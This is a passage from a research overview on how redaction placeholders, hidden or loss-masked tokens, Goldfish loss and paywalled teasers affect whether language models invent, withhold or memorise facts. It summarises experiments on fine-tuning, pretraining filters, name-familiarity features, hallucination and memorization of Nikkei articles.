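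A model can produce a placeholder more often than it appears in the training text, because the same string replaces many different names. Suppose 1,000 rulings each name a different witness, and redaction software replaces only 300 of the names with a placeholder. A model that matches these frequencies gives the placeholder a probability of 30% and each remaining name 0.1%. If the software that runs the model always picks the most probable continuation, it prints the placeholder every time, even though 70% of the rulings still name the witness.

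Using a hidden token or loss masking excludes the gap from the training loss, so the model should make up a plausible witness, much as a model that continues past a paywall teaser makes up the rest of the article. It should almost never write the hidden token, because that token is never the correct answer in training.

Training on a web page that contains "[REDACTED]" is like placeholder training. Loss masking has no equivalent among web pages, because it lets the model read the masked span, while a reader of a redacted page can't see the missing words. It is still a useful comparison, because a loss-masked model and a hidden-token model differ only in whether they could read the span. None of the three treatments reproduces a page where text is missing without any marker.

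### Placeholders in fine-tuning

The most direct evidence on placeholders comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset. Developers often redact these datasets for privacy because they may contain customer conversations.

An early example is Confidentially Redacted Training, which Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) proposed in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*. The method uses a mask token to replace detected secrets, such as telephone numbers, and any repeats of a sentence after its first occurrence. It also adds noise when the model trains on sentences that contain a mask or might contain a secret the detector missed. The researchers trained GPT-2 and a small LSTM, an older type of neural network, on two collections of dialogues. GPT-2 predicted new dialogue almost as well as with ordinary training, and planted secrets were about as hard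 to recover as if the model had never seen them.

Their definition of confidentiality requires that a model trained on the secret be nearly indistinguishable from one trained on the mask. A model that fills its replies with masks can fully satisfy this definition. The experiments measured perplexity and leakage, so such replies would not have counted as a fault.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026) did count them, in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. They started with medical and legal questions and answers from Reddit. They then used a large Llama model to extend each exchange with tasks that require personal data, all of it invented. In one task the user wants help with an e-mail to a doctor, and in another the assistant has to find a nearby hospital in a supplied list.

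The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these dialogues and another on a scrubbed version. They scrubbed the dialogues with Presidio, a Microsoft program that detects personal data and replaces it with a placeholder for its predicted type, such as PERSON or DATE_TIME. In this kind of fine-tuning, the loss covers only the assistant's replies, so the model is trained to produce the placeholders in those replies but receives the ones in user messages only as context.

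The test used tasks whose prompts supplied the personal data. Furukawa and Oprea counted how many answers contained no placeholder, and measured perplexity and the overlap in wording with the reference answers.

| Measure | Medical, original | Medical, scrubbed | Legal, original | Legal, scrubbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers without a placeholder | 100% | 64.3% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 2.37 | 2.47 | 2.25 | 2.37 |
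| Overlap in wording (higher is better) | 25.3 | 24.9 | 27.9 | 25.9 |

The models trained on scrubbed text left a placeholder in 35.7% of medical answers and 15.2% of legal ones, even though the prompt contained the information. This is the clearest case of learned withholding in the training experiments. Perplexity rose by only 4–5%, so a developer who checked only perplexity could easily miss the problem.

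Some placeholders also had the wrong type. The models often wrote PERSON or DATE_TIME in place of the names and addresses of hospitals and law firms. Presidio makes similar mistakes, such as labelling a street address as a person or a dose of medication as a date. The models probably copied these errors from their training targets, since greater caution about personal data alone would not easily explain them.

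Most answers still used the real data, possibly because the scrubbed dialogues fit two different rules. If a user's message says "my name is PERSON" and the reply signs a letter with "PERSON", the model could learn to copy whatever name the user gives or to end letters with "PERSON". When the user gives a real name, copying it produces a usable letter, while the second rule produces a placeholder. Uneven scrubbing would favour the second rule. Presidio missed nearly half of location mentions, and wherever it masked a city in the reply but not in the user's message, the model learned to withhold a city it could read.

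The count does not measure confabulation. An answer with an invented telephone number contains no placeholder and would pass, so 64.3% is an upper limit on the share of correct medical answers.

These results apply best to companies that scrub customer conversations before fine-tuning on them, and less well to redacted web pages in pretraining. The models trained for five passes over a small dataset, and its placeholders appeared in exactly the kind of reply the models were tested on. Court rulings with "[REDACTED]" are a small part of a web collection and look nothing like an assistant's letter, so a habit learned from them is less likely to appear in such a letter.

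### Medical terms hidden throughout pretraining

The best evidence on pretraining comes from research on keeping dangerous knowledge out of models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They wanted to keep out medical knowledge without losing knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

A small classifier labelled every token in FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, as medical or not. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens at all. Hiding the medical tokens therefore left gaps in roughly three-quarters of the documents, far more than redaction leaves on the real web. The researchers pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on four versions of this text:

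- the original text
- a version without the documents that a second classifier labelled as medical
- a version with a hidden token in place of each medical token
- a version in which medical tokens stayed readable but did not count towards the loss

Hiding tokens removed most of the medical knowledge. The largest hidden-token model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their scores fell slightly in biology, but not noticeably in other sciences or the humanities.

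The researchers then trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on example chats and asked them health questions that people commonly type into search engines. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. The baseline answered correctly 10 times as often as the hidden-token and loss-masked models according to the paper's text, and up to 20 times as often according to the caption of its chart.

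The paper prints the answers to five randomly chosen questions. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the loss-masked model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The hidden-token model described botulism as a new cell that results from cell division, then repeated "cell division" until the end of the printed answer. When asked whether lung cancer can be cured, it recommended regular lung cleaning and keeping the lung out of sunlight. Both models described the difference between a cold and Covid as one of temperature, apparently treating "cold" as cold weather.

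None of the ten printed answers from these two models is a refusal or an admission of ignorance, and none contains a hidden token, as expected from the frequency argument for gaps that are never training targets. Some answers were fluent but false, and others repeated in loops. The experiment shows that gaps in pretraining did not produce withholding. The gaps may not be the only cause of the inventions, because the example chats taught the models to answer questions and probably contributed.

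Rathi and Radford found it easy to train the same chat models to withhold answers later. They fine-tuned the models to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer other requests normally, then tested them on new questions.

| Pretraining text | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of other requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden medical tokens | Twice the baseline rate | No notable increase |
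| Loss-masked medical tokens | Slightly below the baseline | Almost none |
| Medical documents removed | Hard to separate from other requests | Nearly as frequent as for health questions |

The baseline model had received the same refusal training, so the doubled rate is due to the pretraining text. The hidden-token model also did much better when the researchers trained the models to output a single refusal token instead of a sentence.

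The researchers' explanation is that refusal training was easy for the model because it only had to separate words it had learned to use from words it had not. Two further tests fit this account. Simple classifiers using the models' internal states could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the baseline. But in small models trained on token-filtered text, such classifiers were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

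The loss-masked model had less of this advantage, perhaps because its input had included medical words throughout pretraining. It also seems to have learned from those words, even though they were excluded from the loss. When the researchers later retrained the models on medical articles, the hidden-token model needed about four times as much text as the loss-masked model to match the baseline.

Models thus made up answers about a hidden subject by default, but later training could use their ignorance to teach them to refuse. This suggests that whether an assistant invents or withholds a paywalled or redacted fact depends more on post-training than on the gap itself. The result may not carry over directly, however, because the classifier hid nearly a whole subject, including its vocabulary, while a redacted ruling hides one name. The model knows thousands of other names that would fit, and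 a question about the hidden witness contains no unfamiliar words that could trigger a refusal.

The information also has to be hidden consistently. In a separate test with loss masking, starting to mask medical tokens only after 40% of training made the method about ten times less effective. If one newspaper redacts a witness's name and another prints it, the model can learn the name from the second.

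Three-quarters of the documents had marked gaps, yet the models still scored about as well on exams in unrelated subjects, which gives some reassurance that models can still learn from the text around a gap. But Ding and colleagues' models also did equally well on many standard benchmarks while differing in how closely they followed a supplied passage. Rathi and Radford did not test that ability, so their results can't rule out that the gaps weakened it.

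### Dropping single tokens with Goldfish loss

Loss masking can also hide single tokens scattered through a text. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) introduced this method, called Goldfish loss, in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* Its purpose is to stop models from reproducing long passages of their training text. The training program leaves out about one token in every k when it computes the loss:

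Goldfish loss = − average of log q(next token | preceding tokens), over all tokens that are not dropped

The model still processes the dropped tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them, so it has to guess at those positions when reproducing the passage.

A small calculation shows why this works. Suppose that a model has memorized a passage so well that it gives each trained token a probability of 0.999. Suppose also that one token in three is dropped, and that the model guesses each dropped token with a probability of 0.95 from its general knowledge of language. The chance of reproducing 16 tokens in a row is then

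ordinary loss: 0.999¹⁶ = 98.41%

Goldfish loss: 0.999^(32/3) × 0.95^(16/3) = 75.26%

The gap widens quickly with length. For 256 tokens, the chance is 77.40% with the ordinary loss and 1.06% with Goldfish loss.

A probability of 0.95 is reasonable for guessing the second half of a familiar word, but too high for guessing a fact. If a dropped token is the first digit of the repair bill in the library article, the probability may be closer to 0.1. Dropping that token alone would make a faithful copy unlikely, and the error would be in a figure that matters to readers.

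The same tokens have to be dropped every time a passage appears. If the choice were random, a model that saw the library article on ten news sites would eventually train on every token in it. Hans and colleagues therefore base the choice on the preceding 13 tokens. They convert these tokens into a number between 0 and 1 with a hash function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same text. If the number is below 1/k, they drop the next token. If the window of preceding tokens is too short, the model will fail to learn common phrases. With a window of seven tokens, for example, it might never learn to complete the name of the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power.

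In an extreme test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss and none with Goldfish loss at k = 4.

The second test was closer to normal pretraining. A model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of mostly web text, in which 2,000 Wikipedia passages appeared 50 times each. For k = 3 and k = 4, its continuations of these passages resembled the originals about as little as those of a model that had never seen them. Scores on standard benchmarks did not fall systematically. The main drawback is that the model learns from fewer tokens than it reads. With k = 4, it has to read 26.7 billion tokens to train on 20 billion.

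### What a model writes in place of a dropped token

When the model reaches a dropped token, it writes another plausible token and continues from there, rather than stopping or leaving a blank. When Hans and colleagues compared the outputs with the original passages, the first wrong token was usually a dropped one. For k = 4, this was true of 81.4% of the passages when the hash function chose which tokens to drop, and of 92.5% when the program dropped every fourth token.

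One wrong token can change all the text a model generates after it. The researchers trained two models repeatedly on the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, one with the ordinary loss and one with the Goldfish loss. They then gave each model most of the first sentence. The ordinary model recited the text. The Goldfish model ended the sentence two words early and invented the following sentences in the same chatty tone, including a claim that the family were neither witches nor wizards. Surprisingly, it first departed from the book at a token that had not been dropped from the loss. Gaps in what a model has memorized may weaken its recall of nearby tokens too, but the difference may also be due to the prompt, which lacked the title and chapter heading that came first in training.

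The text that the model invents keeps much of the original passage's meaning. In the test with 100 Wikipedia articles, the researchers also measured how close each continuation was in meaning to the original. The score was 97% with the ordinary loss, 75% with Goldfish loss and 5% for a model that had not trained on the articles. The Goldfish model had evidently learned much of the content and restated it in other words.

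This may be a more troublesome confabulation for readers than an answer that blames botulism on social media. Such a model might correctly report that the council closed the library because of its roof but give the wrong repair cost. Hans and colleagues measured similarity and benchmark scores but not the accuracy of individual details, so how often this happens is unknown.

Goldfish loss only partly resembles training on redacted pages. The model can still read a token dropped from the loss, so later sentences keep their basis and the model gets no practice in making unsupported claims. In both cases, though, the model isn't trained to produce the missing text and has to fill the gap some other way. Goldfish models invent text at these points, as the models with hidden medical tokens did.

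### Apertus, a large model trained with both methods

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes Apertus, a pair of openly documented Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The developers pretrained the models on 15 trillion tokens using Goldfish loss and replaced some personal data in the text with placeholders.

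The developers dropped a far smaller share of tokens than Hans and colleagues, only 2%, or about 0.3 trillion in total. The preceding 50 tokens determined whether each token was dropped. To test the effect, the developers added passages from old books to the training text between 1 and 128 times, then gave the models the start of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens with the original. The overlap was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for passages the models had never seen.

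This effect is stronger than the small calculation would suggest. If a model had a 95% chance of predicting each of 10 dropped tokens and a 99.9% chance for each of the other 490, it would still reproduce the whole 500-token passage 37% of the time. Either the chance was well below 95% for the dropped tokens, or it was below 99.9% for the others. The test can't separate these explanations because it compares seen with unseen passages, not Goldfish loss with the ordinary loss.

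When the software always picked the most probable token, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model tended to repeat itself, and only 22–31% of the tokens in its continuations were distinct, compared with 54% in the real books. When the software sampled tokens according to their probabilities, excluding the least likely ones, the share of distinct tokens rose to about 50%, but the text was no closer to the original.

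The method failed on 22 of 10,672 test passages, which the models closely reproduced. All 22 came from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. Many slightly different copies of these works exist online, and a single extra line break changes the hash, so a token dropped in one copy can be a training target in another. News articles that appear on many sites could have the same problem, but mainly near the places where the copies differ, because once two copies have matched for 50 tokens, the hash drops the same tokens in both again.

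To remove personal data, the developers used patterns to find e-mail addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced each match with a marker naming the type of data. They left mathematical texts and program code unchanged because the patterns produce too many false matches there. Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not mention excluding the markers from the training loss, so the models presumably learned to write them.

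This is placeholder training on the scale of the web. On millions of pages, the same marker now follows words such as "Contact us at", where each page used to have its own address. If the frequency argument is right, the pretrained model should write the marker when it continues a contact page, and an invented or remembered address when it continues a code file. The memorization tests used passages from books, so they don't show whether it does. Furukawa and Oprea's results also raise the question of whether the finished assistant would put the marker into a letter for a user who had supplied an address. It may well not, since post-training adds many ordinary replies.

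The Apertus developers also left the end-of-text token out of the loss, so in pretraining the model could not learn to stop after a teaser that has lost its subscription notice. Before post-training, it should therefore be less likely than other models to stop at the end of a library teaser, and more likely to continue with a made-up reason for the vote.

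## Experiments on names a model knows and facts it does not

The library teaser gives facts such as the library's name and the decision to close it, but not the reason for the vote. If hundreds of sites carry the headline and only the paywalled article explains the decision, a model's training data will include the name many times without the reason. If a user later asks about the closure, the assistant should say that it doesn't know the reason. The familiarity hypothesis predicts that it will often invent one, because a familiar name suppresses its tendency to say "I don't know".

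The hypothesis assumes that headlines and teasers make names familiar without supplying the facts. It also assumes that assistants decide whether to answer partly by whether they recognise the name, not only by whether they have the fact. The experiments below used athletes, trivia and invented biographies instead of teasers, so they can support or weaken the hypothesis but can't confirm it for news text.

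### Features that respond to familiar names

A language model represents each token as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched these activations for signs that a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often corresponds to something a person can describe, such as a positive tone.

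The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then gave each feature a score:

score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that is active for 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. The researchers chose the feature whose lowest score across the four kinds of name was highest, so that it would work for all four. It was active for "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine". A feature chosen in the same way for unknown names was active for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

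Ferrando and colleagues tested how these features affect answers by asking the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined nearly all of the questions, and when they removed it from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to describe. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

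The researchers had found these features in the pretrained model, before it was trained to decline questions. Post-training therefore seems to have linked refusals to a signal that pretraining had already produced. Teasers could change which names an assistant treats as known, and so which questions it declines, even if it never prints a subscription notice.

However, Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name for which the model got exactly one fact right, which leaves out the names that matter most here. A library that appears only in headlines in a model's training data could easily fall into that group, and the scores don't show which feature it would activate.

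The researchers also looked for a feature that signals a missing fact rather than an unknown name. In an older Gemma chat model, they compared activations just before correct and incorrect answers. The best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In web text, this feature responds strongly to news phrases such as "remains under investigation" and "was not disclosed". The model may have learned the signal partly from articles whose writers state what is left out. If so, marked gaps could help a model recognise missing information, but the researchers did not test whether subscription notices activate the feature.

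### A known name with an unknown fact

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They built a simplified copy of the model from 30 million features, traced how these features influenced each other on particular prompts, and checked the results by changing features in the original model.

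One prompt concerned Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise. When the prompt was an unfinished sentence about his sport, the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing as a question, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. The researchers explain the difference as follows:

1. The dialogue format activates "can't answer" features by default.
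2. An unfamiliar name activates further features that strengthen them.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress them.
4. If the suppression is strong enough, the model answers.

When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess.

They then asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it replied that it had no reliable information. Some "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The familiar name had apparently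 prevented a refusal even though the model did not produce a correct title. The hypothesis predicts the same for the Mill Road library.

This is only one example, and Karpathy's papers, unlike paywalled facts, are free to read online, so the model may well have seen a correct title and failed to recall it. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had to change features by large amounts to see interesting effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so other mechanisms must contribute.

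### Recognition and accuracy in newer models

A name can become familiar to a model long before the model has reliable facts about it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented names. Brzezinka measured how concentrated each model's activations were before it produced its first word. At every model size, this measure separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.95.

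Accuracy, in contrast, depended heavily on model size. Brzezinka asked each model who 42 famous athletes were, five times per athlete, and counted the athletes it got right all five times.

| Parameters | Correct by a strict standard | Correct by a lenient standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

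The strict standard also penalised answers that the length limit had cut off. But in most of their errors, the small models identified the person correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

These results support the idea that a model can recognise a name without knowing facts about the person, but not the idea that familiarity prevents refusals. Across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the models declined twice and hedged once, so there were almost no refusals for familiarity to prevent.

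Newer commercial models are better at separating real names from invented ones. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised 92.7% of public figures and claimed to recognise only 3–5% of the control names, but it matched 66% of slightly altered names to the real person. It gave the right age for 97.1% of the people it recognised and the right country of residence for 87.2%, so even a current model can recognise a name without supplying every basic fact about the person correctly. The age and residence figures don't distinguish wrong guesses from admissions of ignorance.

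Many errors about familiar names occur because the model has stored a fact but fails to recall it, which is a different cause from the one in the hypothesis. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro store 95–98% of the facts it tested. Yet they fail to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answer directly, and 11–12% when they reason first. Reasoning helps with stored facts that are hard to recall, but it can't recover the reason for the library vote if no training document contained it.

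*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) provides evidence against a simple preference for famous names. Each question involves a correct and an incorrect scientist, with fame measured by Wikipedia page views, page length and links. Every model setting produced fewer errors when the incorrect scientist was the more famous one. In one Claude setting, the error rate was 17.40% in those cases and 34.19% in the others. This rules out raw fame as the main cause of errors in this test. The result is weaker evidence about teasers, because models usually have many facts about famous scientists, while a teaser provides a name and very few facts.

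Errors are also common when models are asked about completely unfamiliar things. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models respond to nonexistent concepts much as they do to rare ones, and cites earlier work showing that models fabricate more about rarer concepts. The default refusal that Lindsey and colleagues describe evidently doesn't prevent all such fabrication. A fair test of the familiarity hypothesis would therefore compare false answers about names known only from headlines with false answers about completely new names.

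Such a test also needs a way to tell whether a model recognises a name. For *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026), researchers searched training text for names that a model had never seen, and trained simple classifiers to separate seen from unseen names by the model's activations. They propose that models should give specific details only about names that occur in the training data. The Mill Road library shows a weakness of that rule, since its name is in the data but the reason for its closure is not. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) is stricter, counting a name as recognised only if the model states a true and specific fact that it couldn't have guessed from the prompt. A model could still pass by mentioning the council's vote and then invent the reason for the closure.

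Studies have thus found an internal signal for familiar names in several model families. The evidence that this signal controls refusals comes from older or smaller models, the largest of which is probably Claude 3.5 Haiku, because researchers need access to a model's internals to change its features. For the newer commercial models, these studies measured only answers.

### False confidence about new names

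In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how false confidence arises during training, which studies of finished models can't show. They used a small model with 44 million parameters, trained only on invented biographies. Each biography gave six facts about one person, including birthplace, university and employer, in varying words and order.

The model first learned how common each answer was overall, such as which birthplaces occurred most often. It then stopped improving for a while, and for longer when the data contained more people. When it finally began to learn which facts belonged to which person, it also became overconfident about people it had never seen.

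Confident guesses about unfamiliar people raise a model's loss. Suppose there are 200 equally common birthplaces. For a new name, a model does best by giving each city a probability of 0.5%, for a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3. If it instead puts 90% on one city and spreads the rest evenly, its average loss rises to about 7.6, because the favoured city is nearly always wrong. Zucchet and colleagues saw the loss for unseen people rise in this way as the model learned about the people in its training data, though it was still less confident about new people than about those it had seen.

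Learning real facts about some people was enough to produce false confidence about others. Every biography was complete, so missing text did not cause this overconfidence, and teasers could at most add to it.

The same set-up could test whether they do. Researchers could leave out the employer for some of the people throughout pretraining, then train the model to answer "I don't know" about new names. If it still invented employers for the people whose employers were left out, familiarity with their names would be the likely reason. Unlike Kalai and Vempala's bound, which depends on facts that appear once, this test would concern facts that never appear.

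### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Developers can also introduce unfamiliar facts in post-training. Suppose a model has seen only the library teaser, and someone with a subscription writes a training example that gives the repair bill as the reason for the vote. The answer is correct, but the model has not seen the text that supports it, so the example might teach the model to give specific answers even when it lacks the information.

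Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea with Google's PaLM 2-S. They first had the pretrained model answer each question 170 times, using ten different sets of example questions. They labelled a fact unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the questions. Many of these questions concerned ordinary places and people. For example, when asked where a place called Benedict is, the model suggested Louisiana and New Mexico, but the reference answer was Hubbard County.

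The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped after 5–10 passes through the data, when accuracy on held-out questions was highest, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them barely lowered accuracy. After 50 passes it had learned all of them, and accuracy on held-out questions had fallen. The researchers estimated that accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each tenth of the dataset that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for each tenth that consisted of known facts it had learned.

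The damage was greatest when all the training facts were unknown. After 50 passes, the model correctly answered 55.8% of the questions that had been easiest for it, compared with 95.6% at the early stopping point. Training on unknown facts of one kind, such as locations, also reduced accuracy on other kinds, such as company founders.

In a further test, Gekhman and colleagues used a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model, and replaced the answers to questions about those facts with "I don't know". The last column below is the product of the two columns before it.

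| Training answer for unknown facts | Passes | Questions answered | Accuracy when answering | Correct answers to all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real answer | 5–10 | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| "I don't know" | 5–10 | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% |
| Real answer | 50 | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% |

With early stopping, the new answers reduced the share of questions the model answered wrongly from 57% to 22%, but the model also withheld some answers it would have got right.

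Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, examined how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, the training answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C, regardless of the correct answer. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions moved towards the same split. On familiar questions, it still favoured the correct answer.

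The researchers trained one model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions and another to give that answer to the same number of randomly chosen questions. Only the first model said "I don't know" more often as new questions became less familiar, so it must have had some internal signal for which questions it could answer. Because the researchers defined unfamiliarity by whether the pretrained model answered correctly, that signal was tied to the fact asked for and may not depend on the name alone. This counts against a strong version of the familiarity hypothesis, in which recognising a name is enough to produce an answer.

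Rewards had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options is then worth

0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75

on average. When declining also cost 3 points, guessing was better, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining cost nothing, the model learned to decline. Under that second rule, an answer is worthwhile only if it has at least a 60% chance of being right. Rathi and Radford's refusal training on hidden medical terms likewise shows how much post-training can change the response to missing knowledge.

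These experiments used models from 2023. It is still unclear why training on unknown facts does damage. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) instead identifies interference between similar names as a main cause. After a model learned that the fictional city of Bergadena is in Greece, it made errors about real cities such as Milan. When the new places were named with codes such as "Loc_fcfb42", the errors did not appear, even with many new facts. A general habit of inventing answers should have caused errors in both cases.

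*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related work in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts, which also fits the interference explanation better. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the makers of Meta's Llama 3 models have already acted on the basic finding by matching their fine-tuning examples to what the models had learned in pretraining.

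### How junk text crowds out facts

Incomplete pages might also leave a model with fewer facts by taking up training time that other pages could have used. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured in bits how much knowledge a model stores, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Their models, also trained on invented biographies, stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

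They then made seven-eighths of the training text junk. In most runs, the junk was biographies of 100 million other people, so many that any given person rarely appeared even once. The table compares the useful knowledge the model stored with the amount it stored after 100 appearances without junk.

| Junk text | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million people | 100 | One-twentieth |
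| 100 million people | 300 | One-third |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | About three-quarters |
| 100 million people, with a label on useful text | 100 | Half |
| 100 million people, with a label on useful text | 300 | The same |
| 1,000 people, repeated many times | 100 | The same |

The label was a special token at the start of each useful biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to a web address, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of a document. They did not tell the model what the label meant, so it must have learned during training that labelled text was worth storing.

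"Subscribe to continue reading" resembles the highly repetitive junk, so it should take up almost no storage, however many pages carry it. A million different teasers, each with names that occur nowhere else, are closer to the harmful kind. But junk made up 87.5% of the text in this experiment, whereas Wettig and colleagues classified only 0.9% of their web text as truncated, so the loss from teasers alone is probably small. One-off details in the rest of the web may do more harm than teasers to a model's memory of facts that appear on only a few pages.

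A source label, such as a web address at the start of each document, could also help a model learn that one newspaper's articles usually appear as teasers of a few sentences, without applying that pattern to other newspapers. Allen-Zhu and Li did not test this because they measured only stored facts.

### Papers known only from their abstracts

Scientific papers are a close real-world parallel to teasers, because many publishers make the abstract free and charge for the rest. Unlike the library teaser, an abstract normally states the main result. It tends to leave out the methods, details and reservations.

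In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) gave the full text of about 14,000 articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, which rated how strongly each article stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion. In the other two, which covered the humanities and social sciences, the sections differed little.

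A model that had seen only the abstract might therefore report a finding correctly but with too much certainty. Thelwall calls this a weak form of hallucination. The study trained no models, and its ratings come from a single model, so it shows that the available text differs, not that this difference affects what models learn.

An older experiment suggests that training on abstracts may add little. In *Teaching Specific Scientific Knowledge into Large Language Models through Additional Training* (2023), researchers further trained a model on the abstracts and conclusions of the papers they later used to test it. This did not significantly improve its text-generation score.

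*LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) compares how well models select free and paywalled papers for a literature review. It used a pair of models, GPT-5 mini and a Grok model. Of the papers that belonged in the review, the models missed 30 of the 55 behind a paywall but only 2 of the 16 that were free to read. The paper's hypothesis was that models would do better on free papers because pretraining data probably contain more of them. But some of the papers counted as paywalled may have had free copies elsewhere, and the two groups may have differed in age or subject. Even if the paywall did have an effect, the study tested only how models select papers, so it does not show whether they invent the contents of papers they have never read in full.

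## Memorization studies that use the paywall as the dividing line

Researchers give a model the public teaser of a paywalled article and compare its continuation with the hidden text, which the publisher has. If the model reproduces the next 100 words of the article, those words were almost certainly in its training data. A fluent continuation that differs from the hidden text is usually confabulation.

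A long match is strong evidence of memorization because models rarely produce one by luck. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculate that if a model gives each of 50 tokens in a row a probability of 90%, it will produce all 50 only 0.5% of the time. At 50% per token, which is still high for unfamiliar text, the chance is below one in a quadrillion. A match of a few words is weak evidence, since it may only be a name or a stock phrase.

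### Nikkei articles cut at the paywall

Ishihara and Takahashi ran this comparison on articles from Nikkei, where Ishihara works. They trained a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters on the full text of articles from 2010 to 2021, including the paywalled parts, and saved copies after 1, 5, 15, 30 and 60 passes through the data. They then gave each copy the free previews of 1,000 articles it had trained on. Nearly all of these previews break off mid-sentence. They generated a continuation of each preview by always taking the most probable next token, and compared it with the first hidden sentence.

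The study used two measures. The exact match is the number of characters that agree before the first difference. The similarity score, from 0 to 1, depends on how many single-character edits are needed to turn one text into the other. For comparison, it tested four general Japanese models trained on Wikipedia and web text. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Average exact match | Longest exact match | Average similarity |
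| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nikkei model, 1 pass | 0.56 characters | 25 characters | 0.19 |
| Nikkei model, 15 passes | 0.79 | 48 | 0.24 |
| Nikkei model, 60 passes | 0.87 | 48 | 0.24 |
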